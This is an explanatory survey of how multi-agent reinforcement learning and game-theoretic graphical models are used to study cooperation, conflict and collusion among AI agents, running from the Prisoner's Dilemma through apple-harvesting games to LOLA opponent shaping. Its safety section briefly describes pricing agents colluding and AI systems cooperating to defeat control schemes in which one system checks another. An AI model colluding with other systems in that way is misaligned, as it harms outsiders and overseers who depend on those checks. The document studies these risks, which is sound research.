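# Multi-agent reinforcement learning and graphical models as methods for studying cooperation among AI agents

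## Two ways to study how AI agents interact

In a multi-agent system, several decision-makers act in the same world, and each one's outcome depends partly on what the others do. Examples include self-driving cars at a junction and the pricing programs of rival petrol stations. Researchers mainly use two methods to study whether AI agents in these settings will cooperate, fight or collude. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, they put several learning programs into a simulated world, give each a numerical reward, and observe how they behave. With graphical models, they draw a diagram of the agents' decisions, information and payoffs, and deduce from it what sensible agents would do.

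Both methods take their basic ideas from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. One small game illustrates most of the ideas a reader needs.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, played once and played repeatedly

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed the game at the Rand Corporation in 1950. Albert Tucker later gave it its name and its story about two arrested accomplices. Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. The table gives the row player's payoff first.

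| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so both players defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. This is a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all act that way. It is also a mixed-motive game, because the players' interests partly agree (both prefer 3 each to 1 each) and partly conflict.

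Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could defect alone and get 5. An equilibrium can therefore be a bad outcome. Flood and Dresher seem to have regarded their game as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

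Repeating the game a known number of times does not help, at least among players who reason perfectly and know this of each other. In the last round there is no future to protect, so both defect. That makes the second-to-last round just as hopeless, and the argument runs back to the first round. (People in experiments often cooperate until near the end anyway.)

The analysis changes when no round is known to be the last. The discount factor δ is a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. It can also be read as the probability that the game continues after each round. Suppose both players follow a rule called grim trigger, under which they cooperate until either one defects and then defect forever.

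A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now gets 5 at once and then 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation holds if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying through by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. *Folk theorem with perfect monitoring* (Heller, 2026) works through the same case. The general condition in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) also gives 0.5 after rescaling the payoffs. At δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. At δ = 0.3, the figures are about 4.3 and 5.4, so the threat is too weak to deter defection.

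The calculation assumes that each player sees exactly what the other did. One misread move would send two grim-trigger players into permanent defection. The threshold also shows only that cooperation can last between players who already follow the rule. Two players who always defect are in equilibrium too, at any value of δ, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. A family of results known as the folk theorem implies that, if the players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium for any fraction of rounds in which they might cooperate.

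### Agents that learn

Real tasks unfold over many steps in a changing world, and for these researchers use a richer kind of game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, set out the standard definition of a Markov game. It consists of

- a set of agents, and a set of states the world can be in;
- a set of actions for each agent;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions together;
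- a reward for each agent, which also depends on the state and on everybody's actions;
- a discount factor.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed. The rule may involve chance ("in this state, cooperate with probability 0.8"). Each agent tries to maximize its expected discounted sum of rewards. A Nash equilibrium is now a set of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In many of the games researchers study, agents see only part of the state, which makes the games harder to solve.

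The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can be described this way. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) takes the pair of actions from the previous round as the state. There are four such pairs, so a policy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each pair. One such policy is grim trigger, in which an agent cooperates after mutual cooperation and defects after anything else.

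How does an agent find a good policy? In reinforcement learning it does so by trial and error. A simple algorithm, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step, in which the agent receives a reward r and lands in a new state s′, the algorithm revises the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + δ · max Q(s′, a′)].

The bracket contains the reward the agent has just received plus the discounted value of its best next action a′, according to current estimates. The learning rate α sets how far the new experience shifts the old estimate. The estimates provably converge to the right values for a single agent in a world with finitely many states and actions, given suitable learning rates.

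The obvious way to extend this to several agents is independent learning, in which each agent maximises its own reward and treats the others as part of the environment, so it doesn't need a model of them. But the convergence proof assumes that the environment doesn't change, and here it includes co-players (other agents in the same game, whether partners or rivals) whose behaviour changes as they learn.

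For example, when δ = 0.9 and the co-player's current policy is grim trigger, an agent that starts from mutual cooperation does best to keep cooperating, which is worth 30 against 14 for defecting. If the co-player then drifts, through its own trial and error, to always defecting, steady cooperation is worth 0 and steady defection 10. The payoff table is the same, but the agent's estimates are out of date. As the agent corrects them, its own behaviour changes, which in turn makes what the co-player had learned out of date. At any one moment each agent faces a fixed problem, made up of the game and the other's current policy, but that problem changes before the agent can solve it.

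Du and colleagues report that independent learners perform worse for this reason. But they also note a suggestion that the constant shifting may sometimes help in large populations, because it pushes agents to abandon merely adequate habits and try things they otherwise never would.

This is also why knowing a game's equilibria is not enough to predict where learning agents will end up. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) demonstrates this. A fixed point in the games it studies is a policy at which learning stops once all the agents have it, though a small disturbance may restart it. Always-defect is one fixed point, and another is generous tit-for-tat, which almost always returns cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. Agents with uniform learning rates end at always-defect, and if a disturbance moves them from generous tit-for-tat toward weaker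 reciprocity, they provably never return. With the same payoffs but variable learning rates, agents disturbed in the same way oscillate for a while and then return to generous tit-for-tat.

It is unclear how far this generalises. *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games* (2025) describes "limited understanding" of how an algorithm's design influences which equilibrium it selects. So a report that "the agents learned to cooperate" applies only to those agents with that algorithm, until someone shows otherwise.

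### Drawing the game

The graphical approach models the structure of the situation and leaves out learning. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova, 2025) describes three kinds of node in a multi-agent influence diagram (MAID). Chance nodes stand for things no agent controls, such as the weather or a rival's hidden strength. Decision nodes stand for choices, and payoff nodes for what an agent ends up with. Each decision node and each payoff node belongs to a particular agent. An arrow into a chance or payoff node represents influence, meaning that the node's value depends on the node at the other end. An arrow into a decision node represents information the agent has when it chooses.

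The diagram of the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma has two decisions and two payoffs, with an arrow from each decision to each payoff. No arrow joins the decisions, because neither player sees the other's choice.

Adding that arrow would change little here, because the second player would defect whatever it saw, and the first player would expect this. The arrow matters more in the Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together. *Multi-Agent, Human-Agent and Beyond* (Mu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses payoffs of 5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 0 for a lone cooperator while the other player gets 2. If neither hunter sees the other's choice, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and fear of being the lone cooperator may keep the hunters in the worse one. An arrow from the first decision to the second removes this fear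 without any change to the payoffs. If the second hunter sees the first go for the stag, it gets 5 by joining in and only 2 by not. The first hunter can foresee this, so it goes for the stag.

Vonk and colleagues give a slightly larger example about deterrence. A defender's military capabilities are strong or weak with equal probability (a chance node). The defender sends an explicit or a vague warning, and a rival then decides whether to attack. Both sides' payoffs depend on the defender's capabilities and on whether the rival attacks. No arrow runs from the warning to either payoff, so the warning can affect the payoffs only by changing the rival's decision. In the equilibrium they describe, the rival attacks exactly when the defender is weak, whatever the warning. In all eight of the game's equilibria, the rival attacks in the same cases. The equilibria differ only in the warnings sent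 and in how the rival would respond to a warning that is never sent. Having several equilibria is a practical problem when they lead to different outcomes, as in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

An analyst can also use a graph to compute the effect of an intervention, and can draw some conclusions from the arrows alone, without any numerical values. However, the analyst has to know the structure well enough to draw it, and has to assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium. Training doesn't require this assumption about the agents' rationality, but the simulated environment is also a model that someone has to design.

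### Why safety researchers care

Most work on AI safety concerns one system and the people it serves. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that making each system safe on its own will not make a group of them safe. They sort group failures into three types.

Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to fit their actions together. In one experiment, researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. The two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. The researchers chose conflicting rules deliberately, so the results don't estimate how often such failures would happen on real roads. They do show that two agents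 can fail to clear a path for an emergency vehicle even when each follows a sound rule.

They call an outcome of a mixed-motive game a conflict if another possible outcome would have left some agent better off and none worse off. War and mutual defection are both conflicts in this sense. Their most everyday example is an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. The assistant is doing exactly what its user wants, but if everyone has one, nobody can book a table, and aligning each assistant more closely with its own user would not help.

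Collusion is cooperation among agents at the expense of someone outside the group. The standard example is pricing programs that learn to keep prices high, which they can do without their developers intending it. A more direct worry for safety is that several schemes for controlling advanced AI rely on one system to check or argue against another, and these schemes fail if the two cooperate.

Whether cooperation is good therefore depends on who else it affects. The 3, 3 outcome is good when two herders share a pasture but bad when two firms that are supposed to compete reach it. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and modelling one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse as systems become more capable, because these problems come from the agents' goals.

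*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) had earlier given the field its name and much of its agenda. In it, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues proposed research to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They contrasted "vertical" problems, in which a machine should do what one person wants, with "horizontal" ones, in which several parties' wishes all count. Alignment research deals mostly with vertical problems. Cooperative AI research takes the parties' wishes as given and studies how they can get along, which the paper says requires abilities of four kinds: understanding others, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues argued that machine learning researchers had put too much effort into games like chess, go and two-player poker, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate.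 They also warned that the same abilities could be used to exclude, collude and coerce.

### Six questions to put to a result

A study of interacting agents can settle one safety question and leave the others untouched, so it helps to ask them separately.

1. Can this behaviour arise at all? A single clear example is enough for a yes. The driving test is a result of this kind.
2. Under what conditions does it arise? The threshold of 0.5 is an answer for grim trigger, and the contrast between uniform and variable learning rates is another sort of answer.
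3. By what mechanism? Agents may cooperate because defection would bring punishment, or because they never discovered that defection pays. The two groups look alike until somebody gives them a reason to defect.
4. What would an intervention change? A regulator might ban a practice, or a designer might alter a reward. The effect depends a good deal on whether the agents have a chance to adapt.
5. Will deployed agents do it? Here the evidence has to connect the model with systems in use, and Hammond and colleagues call for studies of how well tests and simulations match real deployments.
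6. Can anyone rule it out? A thousand training runs without collusion leave open what the next algorithm would learn. A proof can close the question, but only for games that meet its assumptions.

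## Gathering, Wolfpack and shared resources: conflict and cooperation that agents learn

Cooperating is a single move in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a fishing crew that wants to spare a stock has to make thousands of small decisions about where to sail and when to stop. A crew that wants to drive off a rival also has to learn how. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) brought this difference into the study of learning agents. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI laboratory DeepMind built two simple video games that were sequential social dilemmas, their term for Markov games with the payoffs of a social dilemma, in which "cooperate" and "defect" describe whole policies rather than single actions.

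### Two games, and how to tell who is cooperating

In Gathering, two players move around a small grid and collect apples. Each apple gives a reward of 1, then disappears and comes back after a set number of steps. Each player can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other player from the game for a set period. Hitting the other player gives no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition during that period.

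In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are that close. A wolf can hunt alone or hunt in a way that brings the other wolf close.

The agents were independent learners, each with its own deep Q-network. This neural network replaces the table of Q(s, a) values from the previous section, because a player sees too many different screens to list. It took in the pixels around the player and output an estimated value for each of eight actions (four steps, two turns, firing and standing still). Each network had only two hidden layers of 32 units.

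To say whether an agent had learned to cooperate, the researchers needed something they could count. In Gathering they counted how often an agent fired while both players were in the game. In Wolfpack they used the average number of wolves present at a capture. Both measures come in degrees, so the researchers took policies from the extremes. Their cooperators in Gathering came from training with plentiful apples and short removals, and their defectors from training with scarce apples and long removals. They then drew policies from the two pools, played them against each other, and averaged the rewards until the averages settled. The result is an empirical payoff matrix with four entries:

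- R, what each player gets when both cooperate;
- P, what each gets when both defect;
- T, what a defector gets against a cooperator;
- S, what a cooperator gets against a defector.

The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and at least one temptation, greed (T > R) or fear (P > S), is present. The Prisoner's Dilemma in the previous section, with R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, has both temptations.

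Most versions of Gathering that were dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas, where both greed and fear are reasons to defect. The fear arises because two aggressive players take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, but with other settings it produced Stag Hunts or games of Chicken, and in Chicken greed is the only reason to defect.

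### What made the agents aggressive

After 40 million steps of training, agents in Gathering fired most when apples came back slowly and a hit removed the rival for a long time. Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "cost of conflict". A higher cost led to more conflict because the player who is hit bears it, while the player who fires benefits from a longer removal.

In Wolfpack, a larger group reward and a wider capture distance led to more joint captures. The wolves found two ways to do this. Sometimes they met first and then hunted together, and sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other.

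The researchers also varied the agents themselves. More patient agents, with a higher discount factor, defected more in both games. In the grim-trigger result, patience supports cooperation because a defector gains at once and suffers later. In Gathering, an agent that stops to aim and fire loses apples now and gains them later. Leibo and colleagues offer this as the likely explanation for Gathering only. When apples were very abundant, even patient agents left each other alone, since neither could eat fast enough to run short. Agents with a larger store of past experience to learn from defected less. For Gathering, the researchers' explanation is that extra experience helps more with dodging than with aiming.

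In the best-known finding, agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering but hunted together more in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is because greater capacity helps an agent learn whichever behaviour is more complicated. In Gathering that is firing, because an agent must track a moving rival to hit it but can collect apples peacefully with little regard for the other player. In Wolfpack it is hunting together, which requires coordination, whereas an agent hunting alone can ignore the other wolf.

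The explanation fits both games, but it is still an interpretation, because the researchers varied the size of the network without separately varying how hard it was to aim or to coordinate. The result does refute any general rule that more capable agents are more cooperative, or that they are less cooperative. A payoff matrix could not have revealed this, since both games can have the matrix of a Prisoner's Dilemma.

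### Apples that stop growing back

Apples in Gathering always grow back, so the game can't model the collapse of a shared resource such as a fishery. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) introduces a game in which this can happen. The chance per step that an apple regrows in an empty spot depends on how many apples lie within two squares. It is zero with none, 1% with one or two, 5% with three or four, and 10% with more. If agents strip a patch bare, nothing grows there until the game resets, which happens every 1,000 steps. An agent hit by the beam is out of the game for 25 steps.

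An agent trained alone learned to harvest sustainably. With twelve independent Q-learners, training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes (an episode is one play of the game from start to reset), the agents wandered around, apples stayed plentiful, and the agents learned not to use the beam. In the second, they became so effective at harvesting that they depleted the apples. At the worst point, they emptied the map about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

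From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered, and eventually rose slightly above its original level. The agents had learned that when apples are scarce, removing a rival with the beam leaves more for themselves. They gradually learned to fire even when apples were less scarce, and so many agents were out of the game at any moment that the apples had time to regrow. Restraint contributed little to the recovery. When the researchers disabled the beam, the agents learned much less sustainable policies.

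Perolat and colleagues tracked the total harvest as well as equality, sustainability (how late in an episode the agents collect their rewards, on average) and peace (how much of the time agents are not out of the game). Peace fell steadily while the harvest rose, which showed that the agents had increased the harvest by keeping more of their number out of the game. Someone who looked only at the harvest would have concluded that the agents had learned to solve the tragedy of the commons.

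In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could fire. It took over a territory, kept the others out, and harvested sustainably there, while the unarmed agents depleted the rest of the map. The researchers then armed all twelve again and changed the walls. Regions with a single entrance, which are easier to defend, led to more unequal rewards than regions with several entrances or a map with no interior walls. The first agent to learn to guard a region did best for a long time, and on a map where one region had denser apples, the others never caught up.

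Late in training, an agent did better by firing than by not firing, whatever the others did. The equilibrium was therefore for everyone to fire, although the group would have collected the most if seven agents had not fired.

### Agents that dislike unequal rewards

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, tried to get agents to cooperate by changing what they are rewarded for. They used two games, Harvest and Cleanup, with five agents each. Harvest closely resembles the game with regrowing apples. In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a river, and waste builds up in the river until no apples grow. Someone has to leave the field to clean the river, which earns no reward, and everyone can then eat the apples that grow. In both games an agent can fine another, which lowers the sender's reward by 1 and the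 target's by 50.

The agents learned with A3C, a method that adjusts the policy directly. It makes an action more likely when the action's advantage is positive, meaning that the action led to a higher return than the agent's average from that state. When each agent was rewarded only for its own apples, the group did badly in both games.

Hughes and colleagues then borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had devised to describe people. For N agents with rewards r, agent i learns from

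uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) · Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where the sums run over all the other agents. Here α is a weight, not a learning rate. It sets how much an agent loses when others are ahead of it, which the researchers loosely call envy. The weight β sets how much it loses when it is ahead of others, which they call guilt. The strongest results came from α = 5 and β = 0.05. Suppose one agent has 2 and the other four have 6 each. With the envy term, the agent that is behind loses 5/4 × 16 = 20. With the guilt term, each agent that is ahead loses 0.05/4 × 4 = 0.05. Since agents eat at different moments, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards fade.

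The two terms worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term learned to have two agents clean regularly, and the group's reward was high. The envy term didn't help there. In Harvest, the guilt term helped only a little, but a single agent with the envy term was enough to make the harvest sustainable, because it fined the agents that took too much.

The extra terms may work simply by making selfishness less rewarding, but Hughes and colleagues argue that timing also matters. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward and does its damage much later, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting the two. The extra terms give an agent immediate feedback. When the researchers tested this by delaying the terms, the benefit disappeared. This is fairly direct evidence about a mechanism, which studies of this kind often lack.

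Both solutions have a price. One fine destroys as much reward as 51 apples provide, and in Harvest fines used up a huge share of what the group gained. The guilt term works only if nearly everyone has it, because an agent without it can live off the others' cleaning. (How trained agents fare with unfamiliar partners is the subject of a later section.)

### Conditions for stable cooperation, worked out on paper

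An experiment tests one setting at a time. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derived conditions that cover whole ranges of settings, though for much simpler games. In their donation game, an agent that cooperates loses c and gives the other agent b, with b greater than c. They fix a policy for every agent and compute the long-run value of each action in each situation. They prove that if the policy's action is strictly the best in every situation, the policy is stable under Q-learning, meaning that agents return to it after a small disturbance.

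Take the rule win-stay, lose-shift, under which an agent cooperates if both agents made the same move last time and defects if they made different moves. Suppose both have been cooperating and one defects once. It saves c in that round. In the next round both defect, so it misses out on b − c, and after that both cooperate again. Defecting is therefore a mistake if δ(b − c) > c, that is, if

δ > c/(b − c).

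With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.5. Grim trigger requires only δ > c/b, or about 0.33, but occasional random moves can undermine it. In simulations, the agents learned win-stay, lose-shift.

Another version comes closer to the apple games. Cooperation brings a benefit b₁ while the environment is healthy and a smaller benefit b₂ once it has degraded. Any defection degrades the environment for the next round, and joint cooperation restores it. Unconditional cooperation is then stable if δ(b₁ − b₂) > c. Agents don't have to punish defectors, because the degraded environment lowers a defector's later payoff. In a group version, everyone's contributions are multiplied by r₁ when the environment is healthy or r₂ when it is degraded, then shared equally. If the risk of degradation rises with the share of defectors and recovery requires everyone to cooperate, cooperation is stable only in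 groups smaller than r₁ + δ(r₁ − r₂). With r₁ = 3, r₂ = 1.5 and δ = 0.9, this limit is 4.35, so cooperation is stable in groups of at most four.

In all of these games patience favours cooperation, unlike in Gathering, because defecting pays immediately.

The analysis also shows that agents can settle into mostly cooperating when they play the donation game without any memory, even though defecting is always better in that case. This can happen if they start with high enough estimates and make random moves less often than 1 − √(c/b), which is about 42% of the time for b = 3 and c = 1. They then explore too little to find out that defecting is better. A researcher who looked only at how often they cooperate could easily mistake this for a solution.

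As in the previous section, always defecting is stable in several of these games, and agents escape it through the randomness of learning from small samples.

### Learning whom to trust

Cooperation can also rest on reputation, where an agent that exploits one partner fares worse with the next. Geng and colleagues find that if an agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q, a simple rule of helping only those in good standing is stable when δq > c/b, where δ is the agents' patience, b is the benefit of receiving help and c is the cost of giving it. With b = 3 and c = 1, no amount of patience is enough if agents see reputations less than a third of the time. But in this model, the researchers decide in advance what counts as good standing.

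In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents learn that as well. In their method, COOPER, each of ten agents keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent, starting at 0. An agent first combines its scores with those of its neighbours in a social network, a form of gossip. It then meets a randomly chosen partner, acts on the partner's score, and revises that score based on their last two encounters. Scores acquire meaning only if they help agents earn more reward, because the method does not define a high score as good.

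Besides the donation game, Song and colleagues used a coin game on a five-by-five grid. An agent earns 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. They report that cooperation and shared standards for judging others emerged together on several kinds of network.

The paper describes the method as learning entirely from the rewards in the game, but the training objective also includes a term that pulls each agent's scores towards the average of its neighbours' scores. This term pushes agents to agree, though it doesn't specify which behaviour deserves a good score. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of an emergent norm than their cooperation is.

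### Why not just regulate it?

In *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026) object to how researchers have worked for years, setting up simulations and describing what emerges. People who build systems of agents want particular outcomes, and they can set the agents' rewards. Earlier attempts to do this, including inequity aversion, relied on hand-written formulas whose assumptions may fail in the next environment. It is usually much easier to judge whether a whole episode went well than to decide what reward each step should earn, so Caftory and colleagues propose learning the rewards from such judgements. Despite the title, they call their proposal a complement to observing emergence.

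Their method scores each episode of Harvest on a measure such as total harvest or equality. A neural network then learns to assign a reward to each observation and action. If the predicted rewards in two episodes add up to s₁ and s₂, the model gives the first episode a probability of

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

of being the better one, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the actual rankings. The agents then learn from the predicted rewards in place of their own apples.

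Agents trained with PPO, a standard algorithm that, like A3C, adjusts the policy directly, depleted the map and never recovered when they were rewarded for their own apples, but they did recover with the learned rewards. One version of the reward network learned, without explicit programming, to give a smaller reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one surrounded by others. When the researchers combined two goals, the second improved without any loss in total harvest.

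Regulation succeeded here, though in one game and with five runs per condition, and the researchers call it a proof of concept. The experiment also shows why researchers still have to study the behavior that emerges. When one version of the method optimized only for total harvest, equality steadily declined, which the researchers knew because they were measuring it. They also needed the unregulated runs to find out that there was a problem to fix.

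A larger difficulty is that the method replaces every agent's reward. This removes the social dilemma rather than resolving it, since no agent is working for itself any more. A company can do this with its own fleet of robots, but nobody can do it with assistants that belong to competing users, like the ones in the previous section that book every table in town. Hughes and colleagues declined to train agents on the group's total reward in 2018 for related reasons. They argued that doing so assumes away the question of why a self-interested agent would cooperate, and that in realistic settings a designer may not have access to everyone's rewards.

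Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, keep some self-interest by mixing individual rewards with learned ones. They also learn rewards from ranked episodes, but they rank them by how well the group withstands and recovers from disruptions. They report that this mixture sustained the group through disruptions and reduced collapses. A later section covers another approach, which rewards agents for influencing one another.

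### How far the set-up decides the result

Several of these studies used versions of the same game, so we can compare what happened when each agent was rewarded only for the apples it collected.

| Study | Learning algorithm | What an agent can do to another | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perolat and colleagues | Deep Q-network | Remove it for 25 steps | Collapse, then recovery |
| Hughes and colleagues | A3C | Fine it 50 | Poor harvest |
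| Caftory and colleagues | Deep Q-network | Remove it for a time | Collapse, then recovery |
| Caftory and colleagues | PPO | Remove it for a time | Collapse, no recovery |

Hughes and colleagues changed the algorithm, the sanction, the number of agents and the regrowth rates relative to the 2017 game, so it is impossible to say which change prevented a recovery. The two rows from Caftory and colleagues are more informative, because the game and the rewards stayed the same and changing the algorithm alone seems to have reversed the long-run outcome. Caftory and colleagues suggest this happened because a deep Q-network keeps learning from stored experience, while PPO learns only from what the agents are doing now, so once every agent is greedy, it has only greedy behaviour to learn from. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

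Cooperation also depends on which agents interact. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks and had neighbours play the Prisoner's Dilemma. On random networks where each pair had more than a 20% chance of being linked, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparser networks led to less mutual defection. The agents' discount factor was 0.99 and the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, so impatience does not explain the defection.

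In a second experiment, the agents chose their partners. When they could see only a partner's last move, telling them who the partner was reduced mutual cooperation to below 30% of encounters. Defectors used the information to find agents that always cooperated and to avoid those that retaliated. When agents could see a partner's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation returned to above 50%.

Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, that models like theirs could be used to test policies and interventions, and might help people understand and control the economy or traffic. The later results make this hard to accept as it stands. Someone who used the apple game to test whether a fishery would recover without regulation would find that it does with one algorithm and doesn't with another, and the game provides no way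 to tell which algorithm resembles a fishing crew.

The experiments support narrower claims better. They show that ordinary reward-seeking is enough to produce unprogrammed aggression, territories and punishment. They also identify factors that can change the outcome, such as scarcity, the timing of rewards and the ease of shutting others out. A trend that persists when the researchers vary something else deserves more trust than any single outcome. For example, scarcity made agents more aggressive in Gathering with both small and large networks. Even that trend depends on agents being able to remove a rival from the game, which they could do only because the designers had given them a beam.

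## Agents that shape one another's learning

When an agent in Gathering hit its rival with the beam, it removed the rival for a while and also affected what the rival learned. The agent's learning algorithm ignored the second effect. Opponent shaping is learning that accounts for how an agent's actions change what its co-player learns. The name is misleading, since the "opponent" may well be a partner. Researchers have developed opponent shaping mainly in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where independent learners usually do badly even though cooperative equilibria exist.

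### Why independent learners usually defect

In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents whose policies consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Each agent got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. If only one defected, it got 0 and the other got −3. With these rewards, cooperating always lowers an agent's own reward by 1 and raises its co-player's by 2. The discount factor, which researchers in this area write as γ rather than δ, was 0.96. Over 50 training runs, independent learners ended with an average reward of −1.98 per round, almost exactly the −2 they would get from mutual defection.

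Suppose the co-player cooperates with probability q after the agent defects and q + r after the agent cooperates, so that r measures how strongly it reciprocates. Cooperating lowers the agent's reward by 1 now and raises its expected reward in the next round by 2r. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile only if 2γr > 1, which means r > 0.52. If the co-player's two probabilities are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, this condition holds about 11% of the time.

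An agent facing a random co-player will therefore usually learn to cooperate less, and so will the co-player, for the same reason. As the co-player cooperates less, any difference between how it treats cooperators and defectors disappears, and in the end neither agent has a reason to cooperate. An agent could have avoided this by rewarding its co-player's cooperation, which would have taught it to cooperate. But an independent learner treats the co-player's policy as fixed, so it ignores that benefit.

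Other algorithms can end up elsewhere. The Q-learners of Geng and colleagues in the previous section learned win-stay, lose-shift, which sustains cooperation.

### LOLA: looking one update ahead

Foerster and colleagues' method, LOLA, takes its name from the title of their paper. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected discounted return. An independent learner that adjusts its policy directly makes the update

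θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁(θ₁, θ₂).

Here α is the learning rate, and the gradient ∇₁V₁ gives the rate at which V₁ changes with each of agent 1's parameters.

A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), the return it would get after the co-player's next update. It assumes that the co-player is an independent learner with learning rate η, so Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂). This expression contains θ₁, which means that agent 1 can influence the co-player's update by changing its own policy. For small steps, the rule becomes

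θ₁ ← θ₁ + α ∇₁V₁ + αη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The last term is new. Its first factor, ∇₂V₁, measures how changes in the co-player's policy would affect agent 1's return. The second, ∇₁∇₂V₂, measures how changes in agent 1's policy would change the co-player's next update. Their product shows how agent 1 can change its policy so that the co-player's next update raises agent 1's return.

A simplified example shows why this can produce reciprocity. Let agent 1 cooperate with probability q after the co-player defects and q + r after it cooperates. Let the co-player cooperate with probability c, regardless of what happened before. If we ignore discounting and add 2 to every payoff, so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1, the average rewards per round are

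V₁ = 2c − (q + rc) and V₂ = 2(q + rc) − c.

An independent learner in agent 1's place would lower both q and r, because raising either makes it cooperate more often, which lowers its payoff. LOLA adds η × (2 − r) × 2 to the pressure on r. The factor 2 − r is what agent 1 gains per unit of c, and the last 2 is how much each unit of r adds to the co-player's incentive to cooperate. With r = 0, c = 0.5 and η = 0.5, the LOLA term is 2 and the total pressure on r is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so r rises.

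q benefits the co-player whether or not the co-player cooperates, so the extra term for q is zero and q still falls. Agent 1 therefore moves towards cooperating after cooperation and defecting after defection, which is tit-for-tat. Once r is above 0.5, the co-player does better by cooperating.

Foerster and colleagues found much the same in training. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, and their play was consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs averaged −1.17 per round and their play was consistent with tit-for-tat 66% of the time.

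The researchers also paired the two kinds of learner. The table shows the average reward of the learner named in each row.

| | Co-player is an independent learner | Co-player uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learner | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

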